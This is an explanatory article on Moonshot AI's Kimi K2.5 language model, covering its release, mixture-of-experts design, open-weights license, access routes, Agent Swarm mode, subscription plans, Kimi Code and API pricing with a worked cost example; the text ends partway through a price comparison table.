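# Kimi K2.5: access modes, API, open weights and license terms

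## Kimi K2.5 and the ways it was released

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on January 27, 2026. It accepts text, images and video, produces text and code, and can use tools such as web search to carry out multi-step tasks. People could use it on Moonshot's servers through a website, an app, a coding tool or a paid API, or download the model and run it elsewhere. Moonshot discontinued K2.5 on the API on August 31, 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Model List*.

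### Moonshot AI and its models

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023 with three other Tsinghua University graduates, and the company announced its first language model and chatbot, Kimi, that October, as The Wire China (2025) reported. The company's Chinese name means Dark Side of the Moon, after the Pink Floyd album, which is Yang's favorite according to Fortune (2026). Days before K2.5 came out, reports emerged that Moonshot was raising money at a $4.8 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026).

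K2.5 is part of a series that Moonshot has updated every few months. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) first ran K2, a text-only model, on July 11, 2025, and thought it might be the largest model anyone had yet published for download. K2 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, followed on November 6, according to Moonshot AI's *New Feature Release Log*. K2.5 added support for images and video in January 2026. K2.6, which Moonshot designed for longer coding jobs and for many agents working in parallel, became available on April 20, the date of Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026). K3, a much larger model, followed in July 2026, and Moonshot now directs former K2.5 customers to it.

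The models' similar names cause mistakes. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K2 Thinking in November, but SiliconANGLE dated the release of K2-Base, the model from which K2.5 derives, to early November. Anyone looking up old prices or terms has to distinguish the models, because Moonshot sold each under its own identifier and retired them at different times. It removed the K2 series, including K2 Thinking, from its interface on May 25, 2026, three months before it removed K2.5.

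### The model

K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, according to Moonshot's technical report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that together determine a model's output. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, about three to four characters of English. Companies also usually bill programmers by the token for using a model.

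The two parameter counts differ because K2.5 uses a mixture-of-experts design. For each token, a routing step selects 8 out of 384 small sub-networks, called experts. A machine running K2.5 therefore has to store all trillion parameters but computes with only about 3% of them at a time. Enough memory to store them all is expensive, which is a large part of why most people rent access to the model.

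Moonshot built K2.5 from a nearly finished version of K2, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, by training it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material. It also added a vision encoder, a separate network that converts images into a form the language model can process. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in its catalogue entry *Kimi-K2.5*, lists the encoder at 400 million parameters, which is tiny compared with the rest of the model. For video, the encoder averages frames in groups of four, so clips up to four times as long fit into the same space.

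NVIDIA reproduces a usage note in which Moonshot describes video chat as experimental and, at that time, available only through Moonshot's own paid interface. Based on that note, a company running the downloaded files could plan on using text and images but not video. K2.5 produces only text, including program code, regardless of the type of input.

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. K2.5's is 262,144 tokens, which companies usually write as 256K (in units of 1,024), or somewhere between 800,000 and a million characters of English. The question, any attached documents and the answer all count toward this limit.

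### Downloading a model and renting one

K2.5 is an open-weights model, meaning Moonshot published its trained parameters, the weights, for others to download, run and modify. The files are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Willison gives the repository's size as 595 gigabytes.

"Open weights" is a safer term for K2.5 than "open source," the term Moonshot uses. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Kimi K2.5*, found the weights of the finished model on Hugging Face but not those of the base model, the version that exists before the final rounds of training. It also found no training code or any other code in the GitHub repository. Outsiders can therefore run and adapt K2.5, but they cannot retrace how Moonshot made it. The license also sets a condition for very large commercial users, which is another reason to prefer "open weights."

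Most users of a model this size rent it, and programmers do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer's software sends a prompt over the internet, and the company that runs the model returns the answer and charges for the tokens. Moonshot's official paid API offered K2.5 from January 27 to August 31, 2026. Moonshot AI's *API Overview* explains that it follows OpenAI's request format, so developers can keep OpenAI's software kits and change the address to which they send requests.

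Because the weights are public, companies other than Moonshot can also sell access to K2.5. These companies, called hosts, run the weights on their own machines and usually provide access through their own APIs. For the customer, using a host is much like using Moonshot, but the contract is with the host, which sets its own price.

Someone who rents access to the model needs no special hardware but depends on a company that can change the price or withdraw the model, as Moonshot did in August. Downloaded weights keep working as long as someone has the machines to run them. The two options also differ in privacy. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026, version effective August 4), users of the Kimi website and apps grant the company a free license to use what they type and the model's replies to improve its models. Users who object to training on their content have to contact the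 company. Moonshot does not receive prompts that people run on a private copy of the weights.

### The five routes

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, lists four places to use the model: the Kimi.com website, the Kimi App, the API and Kimi Code, the company's coding tool for the terminal and code editors. The weights are also available on Hugging Face.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who pays whom | Which terms apply |
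|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi.com | Moonshot | Basic use is free; members pay Moonshot a subscription | Kimi Terms of Services, plus the Kimi Paid Services Agreement for members |
| Kimi App | Moonshot | Same as Kimi.com | Same as Kimi.com |
| Official API (K2.5 closed August 31, 2026) | Moonshot | Developers paid Moonshot for what they used, from a prepaid balance | Terms and agreements of Moonshot's developer platform |
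| Kimi Code | Moonshot; only the tool runs on the user's computer | Members pay Moonshot a subscription that includes a quota of requests | The terms for Kimi members, plus rules on approved coding tools |
| Downloaded weights | The user, or a host | The download is free; a host's customers pay the host | Modified MIT license, plus the host's own terms where there is a host |

The website and the app offered K2.5 in four modes, from quick answers to a beta mode in which many copies of the model worked in parallel. These modes were features of Moonshot's product, so anyone who downloaded the weights got only the model and had to supply the search tools, file handling and interface separately.

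Programmers could pay Moonshot AI through a Kimi membership or through the API. The two are easy to confuse, and Moonshot asks customers in its *Kimi API overview* to keep them separate. The membership included Kimi Code, which gave each member a key (a password for software) to use in coding tools approved by Moonshot until the quota ran out. The API had no subscription, and developers instead added money to an account and spent it as they used the service. Moonshot directs anyone who wants to build a model into a product or manage a team's usage to the API. A small business that used a member's key to run its own app would therefore have chosen the wrong option, even though the technical connection looked much the same.

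The permitted uses of K2.5 depend on how it is accessed. In the August 2026 Kimi terms, Moonshot AI describes the service as intended for personal learning, research, daily life and entertainment. It forbids customers from using the service without authorization to develop or serve products that may compete with it. It also forbids automated scripts that imitate manual use. The license for the weights has no such restrictions on what the model is used for. It permits commercial use, and its only addition to the standard MIT text is a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name.

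Companies that host K2.5 can add their own conditions. NVIDIA offered it as a trial service under its own API trial terms, placed use of the model under the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, and listed Moonshot's Modified MIT license as additional information. Only the Modified MIT license applied to developers who downloaded the model directly from Moonshot's repository.

### What the evidence can show

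Sources differ on the release date. NVIDIA gives January 26, 2026, for both its own catalogue and Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE reported the launch as news of January 27, and Willison and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), wrote about it the same day. Time zones probably account for the difference, since the morning of January 27 in Beijing is still January 26 in California, where NVIDIA has its headquarters.

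Moonshot AI's product statements are the best source for what the company meant to offer and to whom, but they are weaker evidence of how well it worked. For example, Moonshot AI reports in the text of its launch post that K2.5 improved on K2 Thinking by 59.3% and 24.3% on two in-house tests of office work, but the figures in the description of the accompanying chart are 71.2% and 39.0%. Because the tests are internal, nobody outside the company can determine which pair is right.

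API documentation and price lists are more exact, since developers have to write working software from them, but Moonshot overwrites them. The K2.5 entry in the current model list now contains only the word "Deprecated" and a notice about the closure, so a description of the service as it stood in the spring has to rely on dated copies and on notes that customers made at the time.

The published files are less affected by this problem, because anyone can download them, measure them and inspect the settings, whatever Moonshot later changes on its website. The license text is similarly fixed and sets out what a user must do, but there is little evidence of how strictly Moonshot applies it. The most informative case dates from March 2026, when reports emerged that the coding tool Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on K2.5. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor, in a post that Willison preserved,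 and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership. Because the two sides had a deal, the case is weak evidence of how Moonshot would treat a company without one.

Hosts' catalogues and withdrawal notices establish who offered K2.5, on what terms and until when. They do not prove that a hosted copy performs as well as Moonshot's own, because a host can set up the same weights incorrectly. On launch day, Moonshot recommended its official API to anyone who wanted to reproduce its benchmark scores, and referred customers of other companies to the Kimi Vendor Verifier, its published test suite for checking that a host runs a Kimi model correctly. The suite gives much more direct evidence than a catalogue does, but Moonshot was also competing with those hosts for customers, so measurements by outsiders are especially useful.

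## The four modes, Kimi Code and the paid plans

K2.5 ran in all four modes of the Kimi website and app: Instant, Thinking, Agent and Agent Swarm, which was still in beta. Instant and Thinking differed only in whether K2.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering. Agent and Agent Swarm added tools, such as web search and file editing, and software on Moonshot's servers to run them.

### Instant and Thinking

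Moonshot intended Instant for quick responses and Thinking for complex questions, according to its product page, *Kimi K2.5*. Both worked like an ordinary chat, in which the user typed a question, with or without a file, image or video, and saw the reply as the model generated it.

In Thinking mode, most of K2.5's output could be reasoning. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, gives an average of 25,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition in which every answer is a single whole number, and 14,000 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Website users waited longer for answers as a result. Developers, who chose between the modes with an API setting, also waited longer and paid for the extra tokens.

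With K2.5's reasoning switched off, Moonshot got its best scores on the SWE-Bench tests, in which a model fixes reported bugs in real software projects. K2.5 had tools in those tests, including a command line and a text editor, so it can use them without the long reasoning step.

### Agent

K2.5 Agent was for research and producing files. The user described the result they wanted, and Kimi searched, ran code and edited files to produce a document, slide deck, spreadsheet, website or research report that the user could preview and download. Moonshot's examples in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, included adding comments to Word files, building financial models with pivot tables and writing documents of up to 100 pages.

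An agent of this kind works in a loop. The model produces a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then produces another request or a final answer. Each search result and web page takes up space in the context window, so on a long task the software has to drop or shorten older material.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, K2.5 scored 30.1% without tools and 50.2% with search, browsing and a Python interpreter, according to the technical report. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face during the test so that K2.5 could not look up the answers there. The test measured question answering in Moonshot's own evaluation setup, so it is only indirect evidence of how good K2.5 Agent's spreadsheets and slides were.

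### How Agent Swarm divided a task

A single agent takes its steps one after another. If a user asks it to survey a hundred companies, its context window fills up, the software compresses earlier findings to make room, and later reasoning suffers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives this as the reason for building a mode in which many agents share the work.

One instance of K2.5, the orchestrator, received the user's request. In Moonshot's tests, it had the normal search, browsing and code tools, plus one tool for creating sub-agents and another for assigning them tasks. Each sub-agent was another instance of K2.5, with a name and written instructions about its role.

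Sub-agents could run at the same time, each with its own context and searches. When a sub-agent finished, it returned a single message to the orchestrator, which kept the pages it had opened out of the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator could then start another round or assemble the final result. Moonshot advertised up to 100 sub-agents and a total of 1,500 tool calls per task.

One of Moonshot's example tasks was to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The orchestrator researched and defined the niches, then created 100 sub-agents to search them in parallel. Moonshot also recommended Swarm for downloading many files, reading large collections of documents and writing very long reports.

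Moonshot described Swarm as working without predefined roles or hand-made workflows, but the published transcript of one of its own demonstrations refers to an instruction file that told the model to use parallel sub-agents for large videos. K2.5 had to analyze 32 videos of someone playing a computer game, 24 hours in total, and build a web page about them. It created one sub-agent per video and later nine more to cut clips. The idea of splitting the work came from the file, but K2.5 worked out the details.

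Moonshot intended training to make such instructions unnecessary. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and a numerical reward strengthens the behavior that works. It trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed, because it is hard to tell which of dozens of agents caused a task to fail. With the sub-agents fixed, Moonshot could treat the result as feedback on the orchestrator's planning.

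The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (sub-agents finishing their work) + (quality of the final result)

Without a bonus for creating sub-agents, the orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. That bonus alone would have rewarded creating pointless sub-agents, so Moonshot added another for completed subtasks. It then reduced the weights of both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that the final reward depended only on the quality of the result.

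### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also needed a way to measure whether splitting a task had saved any time. Counting every step taken by every agent would not work, because a swarm can take more steps in total and still finish sooner. Instead it counted critical steps. A task runs in stages, and a stage in which several sub-agents work in parallel lasts as long as the slowest of them. The measure is therefore:

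critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (orchestrator's steps + slowest sub-agent's steps)

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the task takes 2 + 30 = 32 critical steps. A single agent doing the same work in sequence would need 2 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 54.

Adding two more sub-agents that each do five extra steps would leave the count at 32, although the total work would rise by ten steps. Splitting the 30-step job into two 15-step jobs would cut the count to 17. The measure therefore favors dividing the longest job over simply creating more agents.

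Critical steps are only a rough guide to waiting time, because one step may be a quick search and another a program that runs for minutes. They are an even worse guide to cost, because the swarm in the example still carries out all 54 steps, all of which cost money.

### Moonshot's tests of Agent Swarm

The best-documented speed result comes from WideSearch, a benchmark of tasks that require collecting many facts from many sources. Moonshot compared how long a single K2.5 agent and a swarm took to reach target scores between 30% and 70%. The score was item-level F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that were correct with the share of the required entries it found.

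The swarm was about 3 times as fast as the single agent at the low targets and 4.5 times as fast at the highest. As the target rose, the single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times.

It is unclear whether "time" here means wall-clock time. In the launch post, Moonshot describes the same 3-to-4.5-fold range as a reduction in critical steps, which it says makes running time up to 4.5 times shorter. In the technical report, it calls the result execution time. If Moonshot inferred the time from step counts, users may have seen a smaller gain.

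In the launch post, Moonshot also claims an 80% reduction in end-to-end running time in internal evaluations, but does not specify the tasks, number of runs or baseline. A 4.5-fold speedup cuts running time by 78%, so the 80% could be the WideSearch result rounded up, but Moonshot does not say so.

Swarm also improved accuracy, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. On BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But the single agent couldn't clear its context in that comparison, and Moonshot counted a task as failed if the agent ran out of context. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

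On WideSearch, where Moonshot averaged four runs, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. The largest gain over a single agent with comparable settings, from 41.6% to 58.3%, was on Moonshot's own Swarm benchmark, which the company designed to reward parallel work.

The swarm could also do more work in total, because on WideSearch the orchestrator and each sub-agent had its own budget of up to 100 steps. This is a reasonable way to test a product designed to use more computing power at once, but it means the accuracy gains do not come from better organization alone.

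An internal test like this can show that a method works under conditions the developer controls. Moonshot could keep the model the same and change only the arrangement of agents, which few outsiders could do with the finished product. The test cannot show how fast Swarm was for a subscriber on a busy day, or how well it performed on tasks Moonshot had not selected.

Moonshot's own figures also vary. Its help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* puts BrowseComp accuracy at 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for Swarm, less than half the technical report's 78.4%, and gives no test settings that would account for the difference. The page also repeats the 4.5-fold speedup for K2.6, although that version could use three times as many sub-agents, so the number may have been carried over from K2.5.

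### Who could use each mode

At launch, K2.5 was free to try within usage limits, and paid plans offered more use and more powerful agent features. The exception was Agent Swarm, which Moonshot offered as a beta on Kimi.com with free credits for "high-tier paid users," a phrase it did not define in the launch post. In a separate announcement of Agent Swarm, Moonshot described the mode as an early research preview open to top-tier subscribers.

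Real use of Swarm probably required a $39-a-month plan at first. KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* gives that price, citing a TechRadar Pro review, and reports that free users could run one agent task at a time. Moonshot later opened the mode to members paying $19 a month.

There is no good evidence that Moonshot ever sold Agent Swarm through its API. TestingCatalog (2026) wrote at launch of "broader access through the API" right after describing the Swarm beta, which could suggest otherwise. But Moonshot's launch post places Swarm on the website, and Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* describes the API as charging for model inference, separately from membership products. Developers could build something similar, since Moonshot published the definitions of the two sub-agent tools.

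Kimi Code adds to the confusion because a later version has a feature called AgentSwarm, which can start up to 128 sub-agents from the user's computer, according to *Mental model*, a lesson in a third-party course on the tool. The lesson describes this feature as separate from the K2.5 mode on Kimi.com, and access to one did not include access to the other.

### Plans and prices

Moonshot AI named its international plans after musical tempo markings. The prices and approximate monthly allowances below come from its *Pricing details*, an older price list from 2026. The last column shows the plan that now costs the same, according to the company's *Membership plans overview*.

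| Plan | Monthly price | Annual price | Agent tasks a month | Swarm uses a month | Current plan at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adagio | Free | Free | 6 | None listed | None |
| Moderato | $19 | $180 | 60 | None listed | Plus |
| Allegretto | $39 | $372 | 150 | 50 | Pro |
| Allegro | $99 | $948 | 360 | 120 | Max |
| Vivace | $199 | $1,908 | 720 | 240 | Ultra |

The Agent and Swarm columns can't be added together because both draw on the same pool of credits. Each column shows how many typical tasks of that kind Moonshot estimated a plan's whole pool would cover. An Allegretto member could run about 150 Agent tasks, about 50 Swarm tasks, or some mixture. A Swarm task therefore used about three times as many credits as an Agent task. An Allegretto member who used all the credits on Swarm paid about 80 cents per task.

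The same price list limits Swarm to 4 "concurrent subtasks" on Allegretto and Allegro and 8 on Vivace, but doesn't define a subtask. If the limit applied to individual sub-agents, subscribers could run far fewer than 100 at once. It may instead have applied to larger units of work.

The shared credit pool replaced separate quotas for each feature, such as 20 Agent uses and 20 slide decks, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Membership Credit System Update*. Under the old system, a simple task used as much of the quota as a difficult one. A task's credit charge now depends on the resources it uses, which is fairer to people with small tasks but makes it harder to predict how many tasks a plan will cover.

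The same plan name can refer to different price tiers in different countries. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* lists Moonshot's monthly prices in China before K2.5 as 49 yuan for Andante, 99 for Moderato and 199 for Allegretto. Moderato was the second-cheapest paid plan in China but the cheapest internationally.

By October 19, 2026, Moonshot had introduced four new plans, Plus, Pro, Max and Ultra, at the old international prices. Existing subscribers could keep and renew their old plans. All four new plans include Agent Swarm and Kimi Code. Credits still reset every month, even for people who pay annually, and unused credits expire.

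### Kimi Code

In Kimi Code, a developer opens a terminal and describes a change in plain language. The model then reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands to check the result.

Kimi Code was already a few months old when Moonshot presented it as a new product alongside K2.5. Terminal Trove's *Kimi Code CLI* dates the program's first release to October 21, 2025, and Moonshot still called it Kimi CLI in its early membership terms. Terminal Trove also lists a context window of one million tokens for K2.5, about four times the correct figure.

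The version of Kimi Code CLI that people used with K2.5 was written in Python and released under the Apache 2.0 license. Moonshot later rewrote it in TypeScript, and The Daily Pac's *Moonshot AI Releases Kimi Code CLI* (2026) lists the new version under the MIT license. The old version is now archived, according to Amplifying's *kimi code cli*. Both licenses let others use and modify the program freely, but neither covers K2.5's weights.

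At launch, Moonshot said that Kimi Code worked with editors including VS Code, Cursor and Zed. Terminal Trove also lists the JetBrains editors. Kimi Code accepted text, images and video, so a developer could supply a screenshot of a faulty page or a recording of a website to copy. In one Moonshot demonstration, K2.5 built a web page in the style of a Matisse painting, looked at the result and corrected it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code*, users could also press Tab to turn thinking on or off.

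### Subscription quotas and API billing

The program was free, but developers had to pay for the model it used, either through a membership that included a quota or through an API.

Under the early terms in Moonshot AI's *Benefit Description*, the subscription included a quota of requests that reset every seven days from activation. Unused requests did not carry over, and Moonshot limited the benefit to personal development. Moonshot's *Kimi Code membership guide*, a help page, also lists a limit of roughly 300 to 1,200 requests in any five-hour window, depending on the plan.

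Moonshot then changed from counting requests to counting tokens. According to a reply in the user forum thread *Error code*, this gave users more for their money when much of their input repeated earlier input. Programming tools resend the same files and instructions many times, so many users probably benefited. But a single request about a large project could now use much more of the quota than a small request. The same reply acknowledges that the tool's error message did not distinguish between the limits.

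Even an expensive plan could run out quickly. In another forum thread, *On $99 plan but ran out of quota in 3 days*, an Allegro subscriber who had renewed on February 28 reported having no quota left by March 3. The reply called the plan "quite durable" for individuals and explained that it had a five-hour limit as well as a weekly one. One complaint doesn't show how common this was, but it does show the main drawback of a subscription for heavy users, who can't predict how much work the fixed price will cover.

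API customers had no weekly quota but paid for every token. This might have cost less for a developer who worked only a few hours a week, but a subscription was usually cheaper for someone who used most of its quota every week.

Moonshot has since brought the two systems closer together. According to Moonshot AI's *Membership Benefits*, members who run out can pay for Extra Usage at close to API rates and set a monthly spending cap. New plans drop the weekly limit but keep the five-hour limit. They also draw on the same monthly credits as the rest of Kimi, so a large Swarm task can leave a member with fewer credits for coding.

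### The models these products run now

K2.5 stayed in the menu for less than three months. When Moonshot released K2.6 in April, it moved the same four modes to the new model, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.6 on Kimi Chat and APIs* (2026). Moonshot also raised Agent Swarm's limits to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls.

Moonshot has since merged chat and Agent into one experience. Users now set how intensively the model thinks, instead of choosing between separate Instant and Thinking modes as they did with K2.5. Moonshot AI's *How to choose* lists K2.6 for fast questions, K3 for harder conversations and agent tasks, and a K3 version of Swarm for very large jobs.

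Kimi Code offers even newer models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code Overview* lists K3.1 Pro, K3, a preview of K2.8 and a fast version of K2.7 Code, though access depends on the plan. K3.1 Pro rejects requests that try to turn thinking off. None of these menus includes K2.5, so a Kimi membership no longer gives access to it.

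## The official API and what it cost

Each request to K2.5 through Moonshot's official API included a key that identified the customer, and Moonshot deducted the cost from the customer's prepaid balance.

### How a program called K2.5

The API followed the format of OpenAI's chat completions interface. A program sent structured text containing the name of a model, one or more messages and any settings, and received the reply in a similar form. The name for K2.5 was `kimi-k2.5`. This request asks for a translation with thinking turned off:

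```json
{
  "model": "kimi-k2.5",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Translate 'good morning' into French."}
  ],
  "thinking": {"type": "disabled"}
}
```

Developers turned thinking on by changing its setting from "disabled" to "enabled". OpenAI's Python SDK lacks this setting, so developers using it had to pass the setting through `extra_body`, an option for fields the SDK doesn't recognize, according to Moonshot AI's documentation. For the later K2.6, thinking is on by default, according to Moonshot AI's *Best Practices for Benchmarking*. If K2.5 had the same default, which seems likely, developers who omitted the setting paid for reasoning they hadn't asked for.

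Some later Kimi models don't let developers choose whether to use thinking mode. K2.7 Code always uses it, and Moonshot AI warns that a request to disable it returns an error.

K2.5 did not retain context between calls, so to continue a conversation, a program had to resend all the earlier messages, followed by the new one. The input grew with every turn, and the price of repeated input therefore had a large effect on the bill.

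Moonshot's API also accepted requests in the format used by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to a copy of K2.5's documentation on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI. A coding tool written for Claude could therefore use K2.5 with little more than a new address, key and model name.

If a long answer kept a call open for several minutes without returning anything, a firewall or internet provider could treat the connection as idle and close it, even though Moonshot AI's servers wait up to two hours for a call without streaming. In its advice for K2.6, the company tells developers to stream replies, which means receiving the text as the model generates it, and to retry calls that fail. That advice is for the later model, but K2.5 in Thinking mode would have had the same problem.

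### The settings Moonshot fixed

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. Most APIs let developers adjust the settings for this draw, but Moonshot fixed them for K2.5 because poorly chosen values had been making results worse.

| Setting | Value for K2.5 | What it controls |
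|---|---|---|
| `temperature` | 1.0 in Thinking, 0.6 in Instant | How strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens |
| `top_p` | 0.95 | How many unlikely tokens the software rules out |
| `n` | 1 | The number of answers per call |
| `presence_penalty` | 0 | A deduction for tokens that have already appeared |
| `frequency_penalty` | 0 | A deduction that grows each time a token appears |

The software divides each score by the temperature before converting it into a probability:

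probability of a token = e^(its score / temperature) ÷ (the sum of e^(score / temperature) over all tokens)

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and 84% of the time at 0.6. Instant mode therefore favored high-scoring tokens more strongly, while Thinking mode allowed more variety in the reasoning.

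The `top_p` setting then removes the least likely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, and draws only from that group. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%, the first three add up to 96%, so the software discards the fourth. With a real vocabulary, it may discard many thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough to derail a long answer now and then.

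Developers had more freedom with the older models. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists a default temperature of 0.6 for the original K2 and 1.0 for K2 Thinking, and both could return up to five answers per call. K2.5 has one temperature from each, which makes sense because it combines the two models' ways of working. Moonshot kept K2.5's restrictions for K2.6.

The restrictions mainly affected developers adapting existing software. Programs often set the temperature to zero so that the same question gets nearly the same answer each time, which is useful for testing. The API no longer allowed that setting. A developer who wanted five answers to compare had to make five calls, although caching could make the repeated prompt cheap.

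### Tool calls, JSON and web search

To let K2.5 use a tool, a developer described it in the request, giving its name, its purpose and the inputs it needed. A shop might describe a function that looks up an order by its number. If a customer asked where a parcel was, K2.5 could return the function's name and the order number instead of an answer. The shop's software then ran the lookup and sent the result to K2.5 in another call.

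K2.5 had no direct access to the shop's database, so the developer could check or refuse each request before running it. But every round required a new billed call containing the whole conversation so far.

The surviving K2.6 guide, Moonshot AI's *Overview of Kimi K2.6 Model*, adds conditions on tool use that probably applied to K2.5 too. With thinking on, a developer can forbid tools or let the model decide whether to use one, but cannot force it to use a particular tool. Moonshot also recommends sending the model's reasoning back with each tool result. Leaving it out doesn't cause an error, but the model's reasoning may become disjointed between steps.

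JSON Mode made K2.5 reply in JSON, the structured format used in the request above. A program that needed the date and total from an invoice could read them from labeled fields instead of searching through prose. The values could still be wrong, so the program had to check them. Partial Mode let developers write the beginning of the reply and have K2.5 continue it.

Moonshot also supplied a web search tool, so developers did not have to connect their own search service. According to the API reseller APIYI, the tool did not work in Thinking mode. Moonshot describes the same limitation in K2.6 as temporary. Developers who wanted both search and thinking could connect their own search service as an ordinary tool, or have K2.5 search with thinking off and then reason about the results in a separate call. Moonshot charged for web searches separately from tokens.

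### Sending images and video

K2.5 accepted images and video through the same API. The technical details come from Moonshot's guide to K2.6, so some limits may have differed for K2.5.

Under the K2.6 rules, a developer can put an image in the request as base64, a way of writing a file as plain text, or upload the file first and refer to it. The API doesn't accept a link to an image on the web. There is no limit on the number of images, but the whole request must stay under 100 megabytes. Base64 makes a file about a third larger, so a request can hold roughly 75 megabytes of images sent that way. Developers have to upload very large videos, and Moonshot AI recommends uploading any file that a program will use more than once.

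Images and video count as input tokens. Higher-resolution images use more tokens, and a video's token count depends on the number and resolution of the frames that the software selects. Moonshot recommends no more than 4096 × 2160 pixels for images and 1920 × 1080 for video, because anything larger takes longer to process without improving the model's understanding. Developers can check the size of a request before sending it with a separate token estimation service, which is useful for video because a clip's length and file size are poor guides to its token count.

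### Prices per million tokens

Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing* lists prices per million tokens of $0.60 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $3.00 for output.

Cached input was text that repeated the beginning of an earlier request. The software stores the intermediate results it calculates for each token in a prompt. If a later request begins with the same text, the software can reuse those results and process only what follows. Moonshot applied caching automatically and charged one-sixth of the normal input price for the repeated text.

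The discount applied only to the part of a prompt that matched an earlier one from the first token onward. A developer who put the current time at the top of every prompt would have lost the discount on everything after it. Moving the time to the end would have kept the discount on the unchanged text before it.

The K2.5 price list had no charge for storing text in the cache. Moonshot does charge for storage with its newer K3 models, and the price depends on whether the text stays in the cache for five minutes or an hour.

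The price list on Moonshot's main developer site gives prices before tax, but a copy on its test site gives the same prices as including tax. Moonshot describes K2.5 in that copy as its most versatile model to date, so the copy is probably older, and the company may have changed its policy since.

### A worked bill

Suppose a developer used K2.5 to fix a bug in a 20-call session. The first call contained 50,000 tokens of instructions and program files. Each of the 19 later calls repeated the earlier input and added 2,000 new tokens, including K2.5's previous reply and the result of its last action. K2.5 produced 1,000 tokens per call. The example assumes thinking was off and every repeated token was a cache hit.

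The new input came to 50,000 + (19 × 2,000) = 88,000 tokens. The repeated input came to 1,292,000 tokens, since the second call repeated 50,000, the third 52,000, and so on up to 86,000 in the last call.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 88,000 | $0.60 | $0.053 |
| Cached input | 1,292,000 | $0.10 | $0.129 |
| Output | 20,000 | $3.00 | $0.060 |
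| Total | 1,400,000 | | $0.242 |

The session therefore cost about $0.24. Without caching, Moonshot would have charged the full price for all 1.38 million input tokens, bringing the total to $0.89. More than half of the $0.24 was still for cached text, because there was so much of it.

It is optimistic to assume that every repeated token hits the cache. If half had missed, the session would have cost about $0.57. Developers could also save money by starting a new conversation once they had finished with the old material, since each call included the whole history as input.

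### How reasoning changed the total

Moonshot billed reasoning tokens at the output rate, its highest. If K2.5 had written 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply in the same session, the 100,000 output tokens would have added $0.30 and brought the total to $0.54.

That assumes the program discarded the reasoning after each call. If it sent all the reasoning back, as an agent might do to keep a long series of tool calls coherent, each later call would have had 5,000 more tokens of new input, which the calls after it would have repeated. This would have added $0.14, for a total of $0.68, with visible replies no longer than those in the $0.24 session.

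Hard questions could take far more reasoning. K2.5 used an average of 25,000 tokens per problem on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. At the API price, each answer would have cost about 7.5 cents, almost all of it for reasoning. A million such answers would have cost $75,000.

Developers could limit a reply's length with `max_tokens`. Moonshot's sample request for K2.5 set it to 32,768, which capped the output cost of one call at just under 10 cents. The limit appears to include reasoning, because Moonshot recommends about 96,000 tokens for K2.6 on the AIME 2026 math exam, whose answers need only a few tokens. Setting the limit too low could waste money, since K2.5 might use it up on reasoning and stop before answering.

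Turning thinking off saved money more reliably on simple work, such as sorting messages or extracting names, than on difficult tasks. A cheap answer that fails may lead to several more calls, so the useful comparison is the cost of a finished task, which varies with the kind of work.

### Comparison with the older K2 models

K2.5 looks much cheaper than the faster Turbo version of its predecessor, K2 Thinking, but slightly more expensive than the standard version. The education company DeepLearning.AI lists Moonshot's prices for both versions in *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. These figures are secondhand, so they are slightly weaker evidence than Moonshot's own price list for K2.5. The last column shows what the 20-call session without reasoning would cost at each set of prices.

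| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | 20-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $3.00 | $0.24 |
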